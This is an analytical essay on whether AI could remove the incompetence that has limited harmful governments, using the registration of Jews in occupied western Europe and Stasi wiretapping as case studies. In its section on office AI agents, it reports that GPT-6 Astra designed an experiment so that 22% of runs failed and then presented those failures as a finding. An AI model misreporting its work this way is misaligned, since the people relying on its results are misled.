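# Will AI remove the incompetence that has limited harmful governments?

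## What government incompetence is and how it can limit harm

Administrative competence is a government's ability to do what it has decided to do, whether the aim is good or bad. A health ministry needs it to vaccinate every child in a province, and a secret police force needs it to find every member of a banned church. Incompetence is the lack of that ability. Most people experience it as a nuisance, such as a lost application or a benefit payment that arrives four months late, but it has also protected people. Governments that set out to persecute a minority or conquer a neighbor have often achieved less than they intended because they had poor records, too few staff or unworkable plans. The American legal commentator Benjamin Wittes called the United States travel ban of 2017 "malevolence tempered by incompetence", and the phrase also describes many older cases.

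Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because much of what governments do badly is office work, such as reading files, matching names, drawing up schedules and checking whether people followed orders. If software can do that work cheaply and well, it may remove an unintended limit on the harm governments do. Whether it does depends on the kind of incompetence involved and on whether that incompetence was actually limiting harm. Incompetence can also cause harm, as when a state misjudges its harvest and starves people it did not intend to kill.

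"Harmful" describes what a government does in a given case and isn't a permanent label. An elected government can wrong thousands of people through one program while running its hospitals decently. Nearly every government accused of harm describes its actions differently, usually as protecting security, keeping public order or saving money.

### The four parts of competence

Getting something done takes a government four kinds of work, and it can be good at one of them and hopeless at another.

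- Knowing what is going on: a head teacher who wants to reduce truancy has to know how many pupils are missing on a Tuesday morning.
- Finding the people concerned: a city that wants to fine a driver needs a name and a current address to go with the license plate.
- Getting officials to carry out orders: a health department can demand weekly kitchen inspections, but the inspectors have to visit the kitchens and not fill in the forms at home.
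- Planning and coordinating the work: a road crew should not resurface a street the month before the water company digs it up.

A government can know how many people belong to a group without being able to find them. A statistical table, for example, may show that 40,000 members of a minority live in a city but give none of their addresses. Weakness in one area also spreads to others, since rulers know mostly what their subordinates report. An inspector who fears blame for a bad figure will write down a good one, and the ministry will then base its plans on false information. Rulers who fear a coup have the most trouble getting orders carried out, because the abilities that make a general useful also make him a threat. Even excellent records of what people have done do not show what any of them will do next.

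### Refusal, law and money

Harmful government programs can fall short for reasons other than incompetence. Officials may be able to carry out an order but unwilling to, as when a policeman warns families that they will be targeted the next day. Companies can also refuse to help, for example by not selling a ministry a database. Covert refusal is hard to distinguish from incompetence because a file lost on purpose leaves the same gap in the archive as one lost by accident. Courts and statutes can also stop a program that officials were ready and able to run. A government may also know how to watch 100,000 people but lack the money to pay the watchers.

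Lack of money is the hardest of these to distinguish from incompetence, because money buys clerks and computers. A rough check is to ask whether doubling the budget would solve the problem. If it would, the problem was lack of money. A bigger budget would not help, for example, a president whose generals hide bad news.

AI would affect each of these restraints differently. It would most directly ease a shortage of money, because it lowers the cost of reading another file or listening to another call. Legal limits would stay in place, but legislators who wrote them when surveillance was expensive may not have prohibited forms of it that no government could afford. In those cases, people were protected only by a practical limit, which is a restraint that comes from cost, labor or difficulty rather than from a rule. AI would not make officials willing to carry out orders they refuse, but it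 may allow a ruler to do without them.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) discuss that possibility in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that meets or exceeds human ability on all decision-making tasks. They note that societies have expected human officials in jobs with wide discretion to weigh moral considerations and accept personal responsibility, and that AI systems replacing those officials might not do the same. They also warn that very few people would end up making the decisions unless governments deliberately build in decentralized control. A government that uses AI to replace slow or careless officials can therefore also remove conscientious ones. If victims survived because the police were unwilling to act, their survival is weak evidence that better records would have led to more deaths, but considerable evidence that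 replacing the police would.

### What a ruler may decide and what the state can carry out

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power that people confuse. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalized negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen (strictly, Lewis Carroll's Queen of Hearts), who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed at once if the person is in front of her. Under real rulers of this kind in the past, a victim who got out of sight had a fair chance of escape. A modern state can tax income at source, retrieve a mass of information about everyone and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day.

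The two kinds of power vary independently, so Mann distinguishes four types of state. He treats them as ideal types that real states only approach.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: Assyria, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly |

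Incompetence limits harm mainly in what Michael Mann calls imperial states, where the ruler may order anything but orders have less effect the farther people are from the capital. The fear is that AI would let these rulers enforce their orders throughout the country, turning their states into what Mann calls authoritarian ones.

Mann's essay gives some reason to doubt that. He remarks in a parenthesis, without testing the claim, that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If he is right, despotism makes a government less competent, and AI would have to make up for that as well as do clerical work. Mann also points out that the techniques that extended the reach of states, such as literacy, coinage and faster communication, never belonged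 to states. They spread through society as a whole, as AI is doing now, so they did not necessarily change the balance of power between a state and its people.

Mann expects a state with more infrastructural power to make more binding rules, and so to be more likely to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal minorities, even in a democracy. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on his concepts, adds that states can use infrastructural power for despotic ends, especially in wartime, although companies and civic groups can also use the same channels to contest the state's actions.

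### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier apply to AI a related idea from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights, while a despotic one is strong enough to suppress society. Liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between the two, and staying there takes continual effort because both the state and the groups that resist it keep trying to gain power. New technology can unintentionally shift the balance between them.

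Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. Their account of the despotic side covers all four parts of competence. AI makes society easier for the state to see and measure, or more "legible" in the political scientist James C. Scott's term, which helps with both knowing and finding. It could also improve coordination between agencies and reduce principal–agent problems, in which subordinates follow their own interests instead of their instructions.

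Monitoring also becomes cheap, so the state enforces existing rules more strictly and begins to watch things it used to ignore. In 2022 the American road safety regulator recalled a version of Tesla's driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned the habit from human drivers, most of whom police had always let go. A law that depends on such leniency becomes much harsher, without any change to its wording, when the authorities can see every breach.

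Public offices already provide evidence of the opposite danger, a state too weak to cope. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI helped the public send more or longer requests than an office could easily handle. Caseloads at some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims. The evidence is tentative, because the cases are only "potential" ones and only some of the surges plotted in the paper began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most floods of requests, but the quickest remedies, such as fees, tend to shut out people who need the service.

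The corridor describes free societies, so it is less useful for understanding a government that left it long ago or was never in it. For such a government, the question is how much more its orders would achieve. The corridor also treats the strength of the state as a single quantity, which doesn't fit a government that comes to know much more but gets no better at having its orders carried out.

### What AI agents can do in an office at the end of 2026

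AI agents are programs that take a goal and work through the steps using a browser, files and other software. They can now do much routine office work. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organizes calendars and drafts research summaries. It scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Agents are less reliable at planning and analysis. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about the context a new employee would get and one attempt at each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did well at coding and data analysis but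 worse on tasks that called for judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set up an experiment so that 22% of the runs could return no answer, then presented those failures as a finding. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Progress is still fast. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of freelance projects that an agent could finish to a paying client's standard rose from 2.5% to 15.8% between the benchmark's release and July 2026. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a supplier's consent, struggled even with well-defined tasks in Epoch's October test, which matters for a government that the leading companies will not serve. All this is indirect evidence about ministries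 and police forces. The benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), for instance, deliberately excludes government work.

### Two expectations and a test

Some people expect AI to make competence easier for any ruler to obtain, including the rulers of poor and badly run states. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue that AI tools give authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, and that falling costs are making them affordable for lower-capacity countries.

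The opposite view is that AI will leave the main causes of failure in place, because a ruler who punishes bad news or promotes relatives will keep doing so even with better software. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

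Neither piece of evidence settles much. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they consider AI a big factor. But governments may have become only more willing to repress, not more able. The tax case shows that accurate information is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that AI cannot help, because that model only flagged firms. An AI agent could have worked on the follow-up, which is what failed, by opening the case file, writing to the firm and reminding the inspector every morning.

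The disagreement is mostly about where failures come from, and that is a matter of history as much as of technology. Four questions make it possible to compare one case with another:

1. Which part of competence failed?
2. Did the failure reduce the harm, or add to it?
3. Would AI repair that part?
4. What else could explain the outcome?

In the tax case, the department knew about the sham firms but did not get its officials to act, and the delay helped cheats. If the government had been using tax charges to ruin newspapers, the same delay would have protected editors, so the answer to the second question depends on what the government is trying to do as well as on how its offices work. The third question has to be asked about a particular use of AI. A more accurate model would have changed nothing in that office, but an agent that chased up the files might have made a difference. Bribery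 or a shortage of inspectors could also have led to much the same pattern of late and missing paperwork.

Judging whether a failure reduced harm also requires comparing the outcome with what a better-run government would have done, and usually no such government exists. The most useful cases are those where one authority pursued much the same aim in several places with different administrative systems. German-occupied western Europe comes closer to this than most cases, because the quality of population records differed from country to country.

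## Registering Jews in the Netherlands, Belgium and France, 1940–1944

Germany conquered the Netherlands, Belgium and France in the spring of 1940 and left most daily administration in all three to local civil servants. In the summer of 1942 it began deporting Jews from these countries on a large scale to death camps in Poland. Of the roughly 140,000 people in the Netherlands whom the Nazis classed as "full" Jews, 27% survived. In Belgium 60% of about 66,000 survived, and in France 75% of about 320,000. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) calls the low Dutch figure a mystery, given the comparative weakness of antisemitism there.

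The Dutch also kept very good population records, and historians have often connected the two facts. If they are right, worse records saved lives in Belgium and France. In *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* ("The importance of the registration of Jews for their destruction"), Tammes (2009) tested this idea statistically and found little support for it.

Population records have raised concern in countries well beyond the Netherlands. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials misused population data against vulnerable groups or built systems that invited such misuse. It distinguishes three kinds of data: national totals, which rarely help anyone plan an arrest; counts for a village or city block, which can; and records that give a person's name and address. The occupiers of the Netherlands had all three kinds.

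### How the Dutch registration worked

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and in 1938 they introduced a separate card for each inhabitant. Citizens had to report every change of address. That year, the head of the national statistics bureau boasted that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and recommended it as a way to simplify municipal administration and support social research.

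The Germans first wanted to extract a list of Jews from these registers, without needing the Jews' cooperation. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who ran the national Inspectorate of Population Registries, advised against it. The cards showed only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, but the German definition depended mainly on how many Jewish grandparents a person had. Lentz warned that tracing descent through the older registers would take years, so the occupiers asked people to declare themselves instead.

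In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who headed the occupation government, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with the local mayor. The form had 20 questions. In Amsterdam, officials checked the answers against the population register, then marked each person's registry card with a "J" and attached a clip so that clerks could spot it quickly. Mayors sent the forms to Lentz in The Hague, who returned faulty ones with a list of corrections. He had comments for 324 of the 526 municipalities that sent forms, most often because the mayor had forgotten to initial a date.

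160,820 people registered, and the Nazis counted 140,001 of them as Jews. Hardly anyone refused to register. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) points out that acquaintances usually knew who was Jewish, municipal registers already recorded religion, and few people in early 1941 could have foreseen what the forms were for.

Lentz's office turned the forms into a card catalog in two copies. One went to the Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung, the German agency that selected people for the transit camp at Westerbork. Even in this well-run country, the catalog took months to make, despite the work of 25 typists from the Jewish Council, a body the Germans had set up to pass on their orders. The German security police did not wait for it. From January 1941 they demanded lists directly from the municipalities, province by province, and in 1942 they demanded new ones because people had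 moved. Most provinces had to supply exact addresses, in German and in five copies, by July 15. Trains began leaving Westerbork for the death camps that month.

Lentz also designed the identity card that everyone aged 15 or over had to carry from 1941. It had a photograph and fingerprints, and the cards of Jews bore a large "J". According to the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*, the card was harder to forge than that of any other occupied European country, and a central registry made it easy to check whether a card was genuine. Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist working for the Dutch resistance, still managed to forge cards and saved hundreds of people.

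The statistics themselves did harm. On the 1941 forms, 18,886 "full" Jews appeared to have non-Jewish spouses, which Lentz's office thought was too many. When the Germans exempted such couples from deportation in 1942, they made the couples declare their marriages again, and by late November only about 9,500 people had done so. Tammes suggests that without the count, the discrepancy might have gone unnoticed and thousands more people might have qualified for exemption.

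### Blom's argument and its premise

The Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom made comparison between countries central to the debate. Blom (1987) examined the persecutors, the victims and the society around them. The Netherlands had a civilian occupation government dominated by the Nazi Party and the SS, while army generals ran Belgium and the occupied part of France and were less eager to spend effort on persecution. But as Croes reads him, Blom gave most weight to the thoroughness of Dutch officials, who registered almost everyone, issued identity cards that were hard to forge and did not sabotage German measures. Belgians and the French had a tradition of evading authority, so their registers were less efficient.

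Blom, who called many of his own points hypotheses, raised the possibility that German police, transit camps and trains could handle only a limited number of people. The numbers deported from France and the Netherlands were not very far apart. Under such a limit, the Netherlands, with 140,000 Jews, would lose a much larger share of them than France, with 320,000, however good or bad each country's files were.

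The claim that Belgium and France had poor registers of Jews is also doubtful. Every Belgian municipality took part in the registration, and Belgium set up a separate register of Jews, while Dutch municipalities did not. Griffioen and Zeller (1998), in *La persécution des Juifs en Belgique et aux Pays-Bas*, report an estimate that about 2,000 Jews in Belgium escaped a count that found 52,000. Registration in France had more gaps. The last French census of religion dated from 1872, the registration form asked only married people for an address, and typing errors spoiled some provincial records. The official in charge of Jewish affairs guessed that a tenth of Jews had not come forward. Even if all of them survived, they would account for only about a fifth of the 48-point gap between French and Dutch survival. In Paris, where registration mattered most to the police, a special section kept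 the file up to date.

The identity card is a better candidate. A person who left a registered address still had to get past checkpoints, and Jews in Belgium obtained enough false papers to hamper the deportations. Nobody has measured how many more people in the Netherlands would have survived if the card had been easier to copy.

### One registration system, many survival rates

Croes and Tammes tested the argument within the Netherlands, where many town halls had kept copies of the lists they gave the Germans. They matched the names against a memorial book of the dead and calculated survival rates for 306 municipalities, covering 126,619 people. Their average survival rate was about 2.5 percentage points too high because a misspelled name could make a victim look like a survivor.

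Every Dutch municipality had used the same forms under the same order, yet survival ranged from 20% in the province of Drenthe to about 56% in Zeeland. Zeeland's figure rests on only 174 people, but survival differed just as much between places with more registered Jews. In Winschoten 12% of 430 survived, and in Enschede 52% of 1,264. The rate was 23% in the city of Groningen and 46% in the city of Utrecht. Some officials in Zeeland had even begun drawing up lists in June 1940, before anyone ordered them to. Rates also varied in France. *The 993rd Man*, a review in La Vie des idées, reports that the authorities deported 47% of the 991 Jews in a study of the mining town of Lens, compared with 25% nationally.

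Croes concludes that the nearly complete registration cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate. That goes further than his evidence allows. Every Dutch municipality registered its Jews, so registration doesn't explain why survival differed between municipalities, but it may still have lowered survival in all of them. The data contain no unregistered town to compare with the rest. They do show that registration did not make a person's death certain.

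A comparison with people who stayed off the register is missing. Seltzer and Anderson believe they have found such people among Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, who had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews. They consider avoidance of registration the best explanation. Croes's figures make this hard to accept. He and Tammes found no difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews nationally. Jews of other foreign nationalities did survive more often, but the study included only people on the lists, so something other than staying unregistered must have helped them, perhaps earlier experience of persecution.

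A smaller share of Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German, as measured by dismissals after the war. A pro-German mayor made no significant difference. In the province of Utrecht, where 51% of Jews survived, a special branch of the city's detective force did most of the hunting for Jews in hiding. The branch was loosely supervised, and its detectives let many people go, sometimes for money. The occupiers' files were in good order, but their failure to get officials to carry out orders saved lives.

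### The comparison of 21 countries and areas

Tammes widened the test to 21 countries or areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. He gave each a score of 1 if the authorities registered Jews before deporting or killing them, 2 if they did so late or only in part, and 3 if they did not do it at all. He then fitted a straight line to the percentage of Jews who died:

Predicted death rate = 48.8 + 10.6 × score

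The line rises from about 59% where registration came first to about 81% where there was none, the opposite of what one would expect if registration made persecution deadlier. But if there were no relationship, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five (p = 0.196), so the result is not statistically significant. Tammes concludes that registration by itself had no significant effect.

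The regression mainly shows that mass murder did not require a register. In Lithuania, Latvia and Ukraine, German killing squads and their helpers shot most victims in or near their home towns. Many Jews there lived close together, and neighbors or local police pointed them out. We can infer little from this about Amsterdam or Paris, where the Germans wanted to keep public order and needed addresses. The regression also covers only 21 cases, which differ in many other ways, so its failure to detect an effect is weak evidence that there was none.

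Denmark was the only country in northwestern Europe without a registration of Jews, and fewer than 2% of its Jews died. But news of the planned arrests also leaked, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people by boat to neutral Sweden. In Tammes's terms, registration made Jews visible on paper but did not always make them findable. In Rome in October 1943, the SS officer Theodor Dannecker had a stolen membership list of the Jewish community, a second list from the interior ministry and a map of the city. But rumors had circulated for days, and many people had left home.

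He is less dismissive when he discusses the Netherlands alone. He says the high death toll there seems partly due to registration, because most victims either received a summons at their registered address or were at that address when the police came. This fits the events better than his overall conclusion does. Registration probably sped up the first year of Dutch deportations, though nobody can say by how much.

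### Antwerp and Brussels

Antwerp and Brussels had the two largest Jewish communities in Belgium and the same registration rules. Municipal clerks in both cities made a card for each Jew over 15 and had to record changes of address. Antwerp hired 40 temporary staff for its register and updated the cards every day. Brussels hired 20, made each card in duplicate and noted the registration on identity cards and on birth, marriage and death certificates. About 35% of Antwerp's Jews survived, compared with 63% in Brussels.

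The police in Antwerp were less reluctant than those in Brussels to help round up Jews, and the German security police compelled them to take part. Most of the roughly 4,300 arrests in which Belgian authorities and regular police had a direct role took place in Antwerp. In Brussels the Germans had a comparable register but less help arresting the people listed in it.

Factors other than the police may have contributed to this contrast. The historian Lieven Saerens, the source of these figures, notes that Antwerp had also registered foreign Jews earlier and kept a more accurate record of who collected the compulsory yellow star in 1942. Most of Antwerp's Jews lived in one district by the central station, where a raid could catch many at once. Even so, the contrast is hard to explain without the role of the police.

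### How the Germans organized the deportations

The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller look for the main causes in how the deportations worked. Their *General Introduction Part II*, written for EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives, compares the forces available in each country.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in the country | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
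| German police | 4,700 | 1,800 | 7,400 |
| Share of victims taken with a direct role for the regular local police | 24% | 17% | at least 61%, including deaths in French-run camps |

In Belgium and the Netherlands the Germans began with written summonses, which about half the recipients ignored. For the time being the Germans had to rely on threats, as the Dutch police had not used a database to track these people down. In Amsterdam the Germans took hostages and announced that anyone who failed to report would be sent to Mauthausen, a concentration camp that Jews already knew meant death.

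The Germans combined the threats with deception. Temporary exemptions covered 46,000 people in December 1942, and many holders stayed at their legal addresses until the Germans canceled the exemptions group by group. Jewish men in Dutch labor camps thought their work protected them, but in October 1942 the police seized them and their families, more than 12,000 people in all. The seizures extended to hospitals, orphanages and old people's homes from January 1943. These seizures accounted for about a fifth of everyone deported from the Netherlands. An accurate register suited this method because people who hoped for an exemption had a reason to stay at their registered addresses.

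Croes doubts that exemptions can explain the national figure, since they were much rarer outside Amsterdam and survival was low in many other towns. He points instead to the hunt for people in hiding. He estimates that the Germans and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of about 28,000 people hiding in the Netherlands, compared with at most 8,240 of a similar number in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, reply that the 12,000 included people punished for other offenses, such as breaking the curfew, and estimate that about a third of those in hiding were caught.

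The people hunting Jews in hiding relied on money and informers rather than good files. In Rotterdam the police arrested at least 897 Jews in hiding, but the registers at the Westerbork transit camp listed only 285 punishment cases from the city. In Amsterdam a group of 54 Dutch Nazis, who were paid for each Jew they caught, captured about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding.

In Belgium the Germans used open violence from August 1942. This warned the remaining Jews, most of them immigrants from eastern Europe who had faced persecution before, and they sold their furniture and disappeared. By December the head of the military administration had reported to Berlin that further transports would be very difficult. Organized hiding networks appeared about eight months earlier than in the Netherlands, partly because the Germans had started conscripting Belgians for work in Germany. The Germans'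 choice of open violence was a planning failure that reduced the harm they did.

In France, the deportations depended on the French government at Vichy, which had its own antisemitic laws. In July 1942 French police used names and addresses from French files to arrest almost 13,000 Jews around Paris, and in August the government handed over more than 10,000 from the unoccupied south. Then churches protested and the United States applied pressure, and in September Vichy suspended mass arrests. The French police still had their files and men, and the Germans had 30 trains ready for October. The trains did not run because the Vichy government, a willing partner weeks earlier, refused to continue, largely for political reasons.

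Refusal had less effect in the Netherlands, because the Germans could replace the people who refused. When regular Dutch policemen grew reluctant after a few weeks of evening arrests in 1942, units of Dutch Nazis took over. Griffioen and Zeller still attribute about a third of the gap between Dutch and Belgian death rates to the regular police. Dutch officers arrested almost 19% of all Jews in the Netherlands, while Belgian officers helped arrest about 7% of those in Belgium.

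Between March and July 1943 the Germans also sent more than 34,000 people from the Netherlands to the Sobibor death camp, while transports from Belgium and France had slowed. Blom does not know why the Germans sent the trains to the Netherlands, but he suspects that they favored the country where deportation ran smoothly. If so, efficient administration sped up the planned deportations and also led the Germans to add more. De Haan (1997) argues instead that all such national factors mattered little compared with German policy and the course of the war.

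### Lists that people hid, delayed or destroyed

In Athens, Italian officials destroyed the lists of Jews when their forces withdrew in 1943. The Germans told the community to write a new list, but Rabbi Elia Barzilai and its other leaders refused. A German general then ordered Jews to report to the synagogue in person, and deportations from the city followed in March 1944. According to Tammes, destroying the lists delayed the Germans, and some people may have used that time to escape, but the Germans found another way to compile the information. In Denmark, the community moved its records into public archives shortly before a German raid, and the raiders found little, though the warning and the boats to Sweden probably mattered more.

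The most famous saboteur is René Carmille, the head of France's statistical service. In the popular version, repeated in Marginal Revolution's *hacking the nazis* (2017), he saved thousands of Jews by reprogramming his machines so that they never punched column 11, which recorded religion. A 2020 article in La Jaune et la Rouge, the École polytechnique's alumni magazine, gives a more modest account. Question 11 served only to excuse some young men who had declared themselves Jewish from compulsory youth camps. Separately, Carmille used spoken instructions to delay the processing of about 110,000 forms for the government's commissariat for Jewish affairs. After three years, his offices had produced only an anonymous statistical table, which was still unfinished when the Germans arrested him in February 1944.

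The delay seems real, but it has not been shown to have saved thousands of lives. The Paris police had their own card file and used French lists for the arrests of July 1942, while Carmille's forms sat unprocessed. Seltzer and Anderson place him among the statisticians who put vulnerable people at greater risk by proposing large new collections of data. He may have kept a better tool from the persecutors, but they could still use the existing records.

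In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that housed Lentz's inspectorate and burned most of the original registration forms. The raid came too late to affect the last big roundups in Amsterdam, which had taken place seven months before, and copies of the information existed elsewhere. In 1946 the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in the registry cards marked with a "J" so that they could be destroyed. Croes suspects that the new government wanted no incriminating material in its archives. The lists that Croes and Tammes later used survived because town halls had kept copies.

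### What a linked database would have changed

A modern state that links its records of births, marriages, addresses and religious membership could skip the registration order. Lentz expected a search through older registers to take years. Once they were digitized, a computer would need days at most. In March 1942 he asked mayors to search their card files for Jewish-sounding names and for relatives of registered Jews, but it is unclear how many did this tedious work. Today an AI system could do it for the whole country, though it would wrongly identify many people because of their surnames. People would no longer receive a form to fill in, so they would lose the warning it gave and the small chance to refuse.

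Linking records would have helped the authorities most in France, where the government had not asked about religion since 1872, though a database can link only what some office has recorded. Forgery would also have been harder. An officer who could compare a face with a central record in seconds would have caught even a skillfully altered card, unless someone had altered the record too. Any manager could have seen on a screen that Carmille's offices were slow, and another office could have processed the same data overnight.

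Better data would not have given the Germans the police that Vichy withheld, or removed the boats that carried Danish Jews to Sweden. In Brussels, a good register was much less useful without willing local police. A government would need technology other than a register to do without them.

People in hiding were the hardest to find, and about 16,100 of them survived in the Netherlands. A population register gives only a person's last legal address, which someone in hiding avoids. In 1943 finding them depended on neighbors and paid informers, who missed more than half. Phone locations, bank payments and grocery orders, if linked to the register, could expose such people by showing, for example, that a house with three registered residents buys food for seven. Keeping these data separate from the register, or deleting them, would protect people in hiding only if the same were done with all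 copies.

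## East Germany's secret police and the shortage of people to listen

Police can learn from a population register where people live, but not what they say to one another. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, spent four decades trying to find out. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people in a country of 16.4 million (Jedlitschka 2012, *The Lives of Others*). The Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Another 189,000 people worked for the Stasi as unofficial informants. Its officers saw themselves as defenders of a workers' state against enemies at home and abroad. They called themselves Chekists, after the secret police that the Bolsheviks founded in 1917 (Gieseke, *The History of the Stasi*).

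In the fall of 1989 hundreds of thousands of people protested and brought the government down, and in January 1990 its successor had to dissolve the Stasi. One explanation for the Stasi's failure is that it had too few staff to read or listen to everything it collected. Another is that its officers misunderstood what they heard because they shared the beliefs of the ruling Socialist Unity Party. AI would do much to relieve the shortage of staff, but it might do little to correct the officers' misunderstanding.

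### Letters, telephones and informants

Informants reported conversations that the Stasi had no microphone to record. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who had been an informant since 1964, defended dissidents and conscientious objectors and prayed with some of them. In 1988 he wept with a client in pretrial detention. Gieseke writes that during that case Schnur met his Stasi handler almost every night and passed on what his clients had told him in confidence.

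The Stasi's mail department worked in post office rooms that postal workers could not enter. People in the city of Erfurt posted an average of 90,000 items a day, and the Stasi opened 3,000 of them. The East German news agency released this figure in January 1990, and *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (Popplewell, 1992) cites it. The Stasi's handling probably slowed the mail. When the department closed its branches in November 1989, the head of Berlin's railway post office drew up a plan for faster delivery, according to a document in the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi Records Archive's online collection.

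The Stasi's Department 26 was responsible for tapping telephones. Schmole's *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* ("Listening, Observing, Bugging and Marking") reconstructs the department's history from its files. In the 1960s its staff listened through headphones and wrote conversations down by hand, or rewound tapes repeatedly to separate useful remarks from talk about relatives. Later, recorders started automatically when someone picked up the receiver. A system introduced in 1986 also identified the number called. By the end of the decade the Stasi could run nearly 20,000 taps at once in East Berlin alone. Tape was scarce, so staff typed up recordings and reused the tapes.

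Bugging a room took more work. Officers broke in secretly, or recruited a neighbor and drilled through the wall. According to another page of the Stasi-Mediathek, a running tap or a radio could make the recording useless, and people who suspected a bug used both. The officers also sometimes lacked discipline. After preparing an apartment for bugging in 1983, men from Department 26 left with a video game and, apparently, a cassette recorder and the bathroom scale. They promised to make amends, and nobody punished them.

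Local evaluation groups entered names into a central database and through it reached the files of the department that dealt with the opposition. The central card index covered about six million people, a million of them West Germans. County offices compiled reports on the public mood, district offices condensed them, and the Central Evaluation and Information Group at headquarters turned them into papers for Minister Erich Mielke and other leaders.

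### More calls than anyone could hear

Schmole gives figures that show how little of what the Stasi tapped it also wrote down.

| | Calls tapped | Calls transcribed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Berlin unit, October 28, 1978 | 783 | 189 | 24% |
| Leipzig district, January–September 1989 | 248,325 | 14,945 | 6% |
| Karl-Marx-Stadt district, January–September 1989 | 444,000 | 10,266 | 2% |

The missing transcripts don't prove that nobody listened, because most calls contained nothing a secret policeman would want. From its 783 calls, the Berlin unit extracted 33 items it considered important, including one plan to escape to the West, along with 92 notes on people's moods and opinions. But somebody had to go through all the calls to find those items. The workload was also growing, with Leipzig tapping 40% more calls in those nine months than in the whole of 1985.

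Historians have since run into the same difficulty. *Fasse Dich kurz!* ("Keep it short!"; Kowalczuk and Polzin, 2014) is a selection of the Stasi's records of telephone calls between East Berlin dissidents and their supporters abroad. It covers only five years and a fairly small group of people, but there was so much material that Kowalczuk and Polzin could not finish it by the fall of 2009, as they had hoped.

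A rough calculation shows how much more the Stasi could tap than it could listen to. Suppose it had used all 20,000 taps in East Berlin and wanted someone to hear every word.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Talk recorded | 20,000 lines, 30 minutes a day each | 3.65 million hours a year |
| Work for human listeners | 2 hours to hear and note down each hour of talk | 7.3 million hours a year |
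| Staff needed | 1,760 working hours a year each | about 4,150 people |
| Cost of staff | $30,000 a year each | about $124 million a year |
| Cost of software | $0.50 to transcribe and summarize each hour | about $1.8 million a year |

Only the number of taps comes from the archives. The dollar amounts are round numbers for a government doing this today, not East German wages or a particular company's prices. The main result does not depend on them. Department 26 had just over 400 people in Berlin and about 600 in the districts, most of them technicians. Hearing everything would have taken about 1,400 listeners in Berlin, even if each line carried only ten minutes of talk a day. Under these assumptions, software would stay cheaper than people until it cost about $34 per hour of talk, so the cost comparison is also fairly robust.

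Even with software, the secret police would still need human readers. If calls lasted five minutes on average, 20,000 lines would carry 120,000 calls a day. If 4% of those contained something important, as in the Berlin unit's sample from 1978, officers would receive about 5,000 summaries a day, before counting false alarms. They would have to decide which ones mattered and what to do about them.

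The American security technologist Bruce Schneier expects AI to end the shortage of listeners. In his December 2023 essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, he distinguishes surveillance from spying. A detective conducting surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while one who is spying plants a bug and reports what they said. The internet made surveillance much less work, because phones and bank cards now record people's movements and purchases automatically. Spying remained labor-intensive because a person still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Language models can now do that work, by summarizing an hour's talk on a page or sorting millions of conversations by topic.

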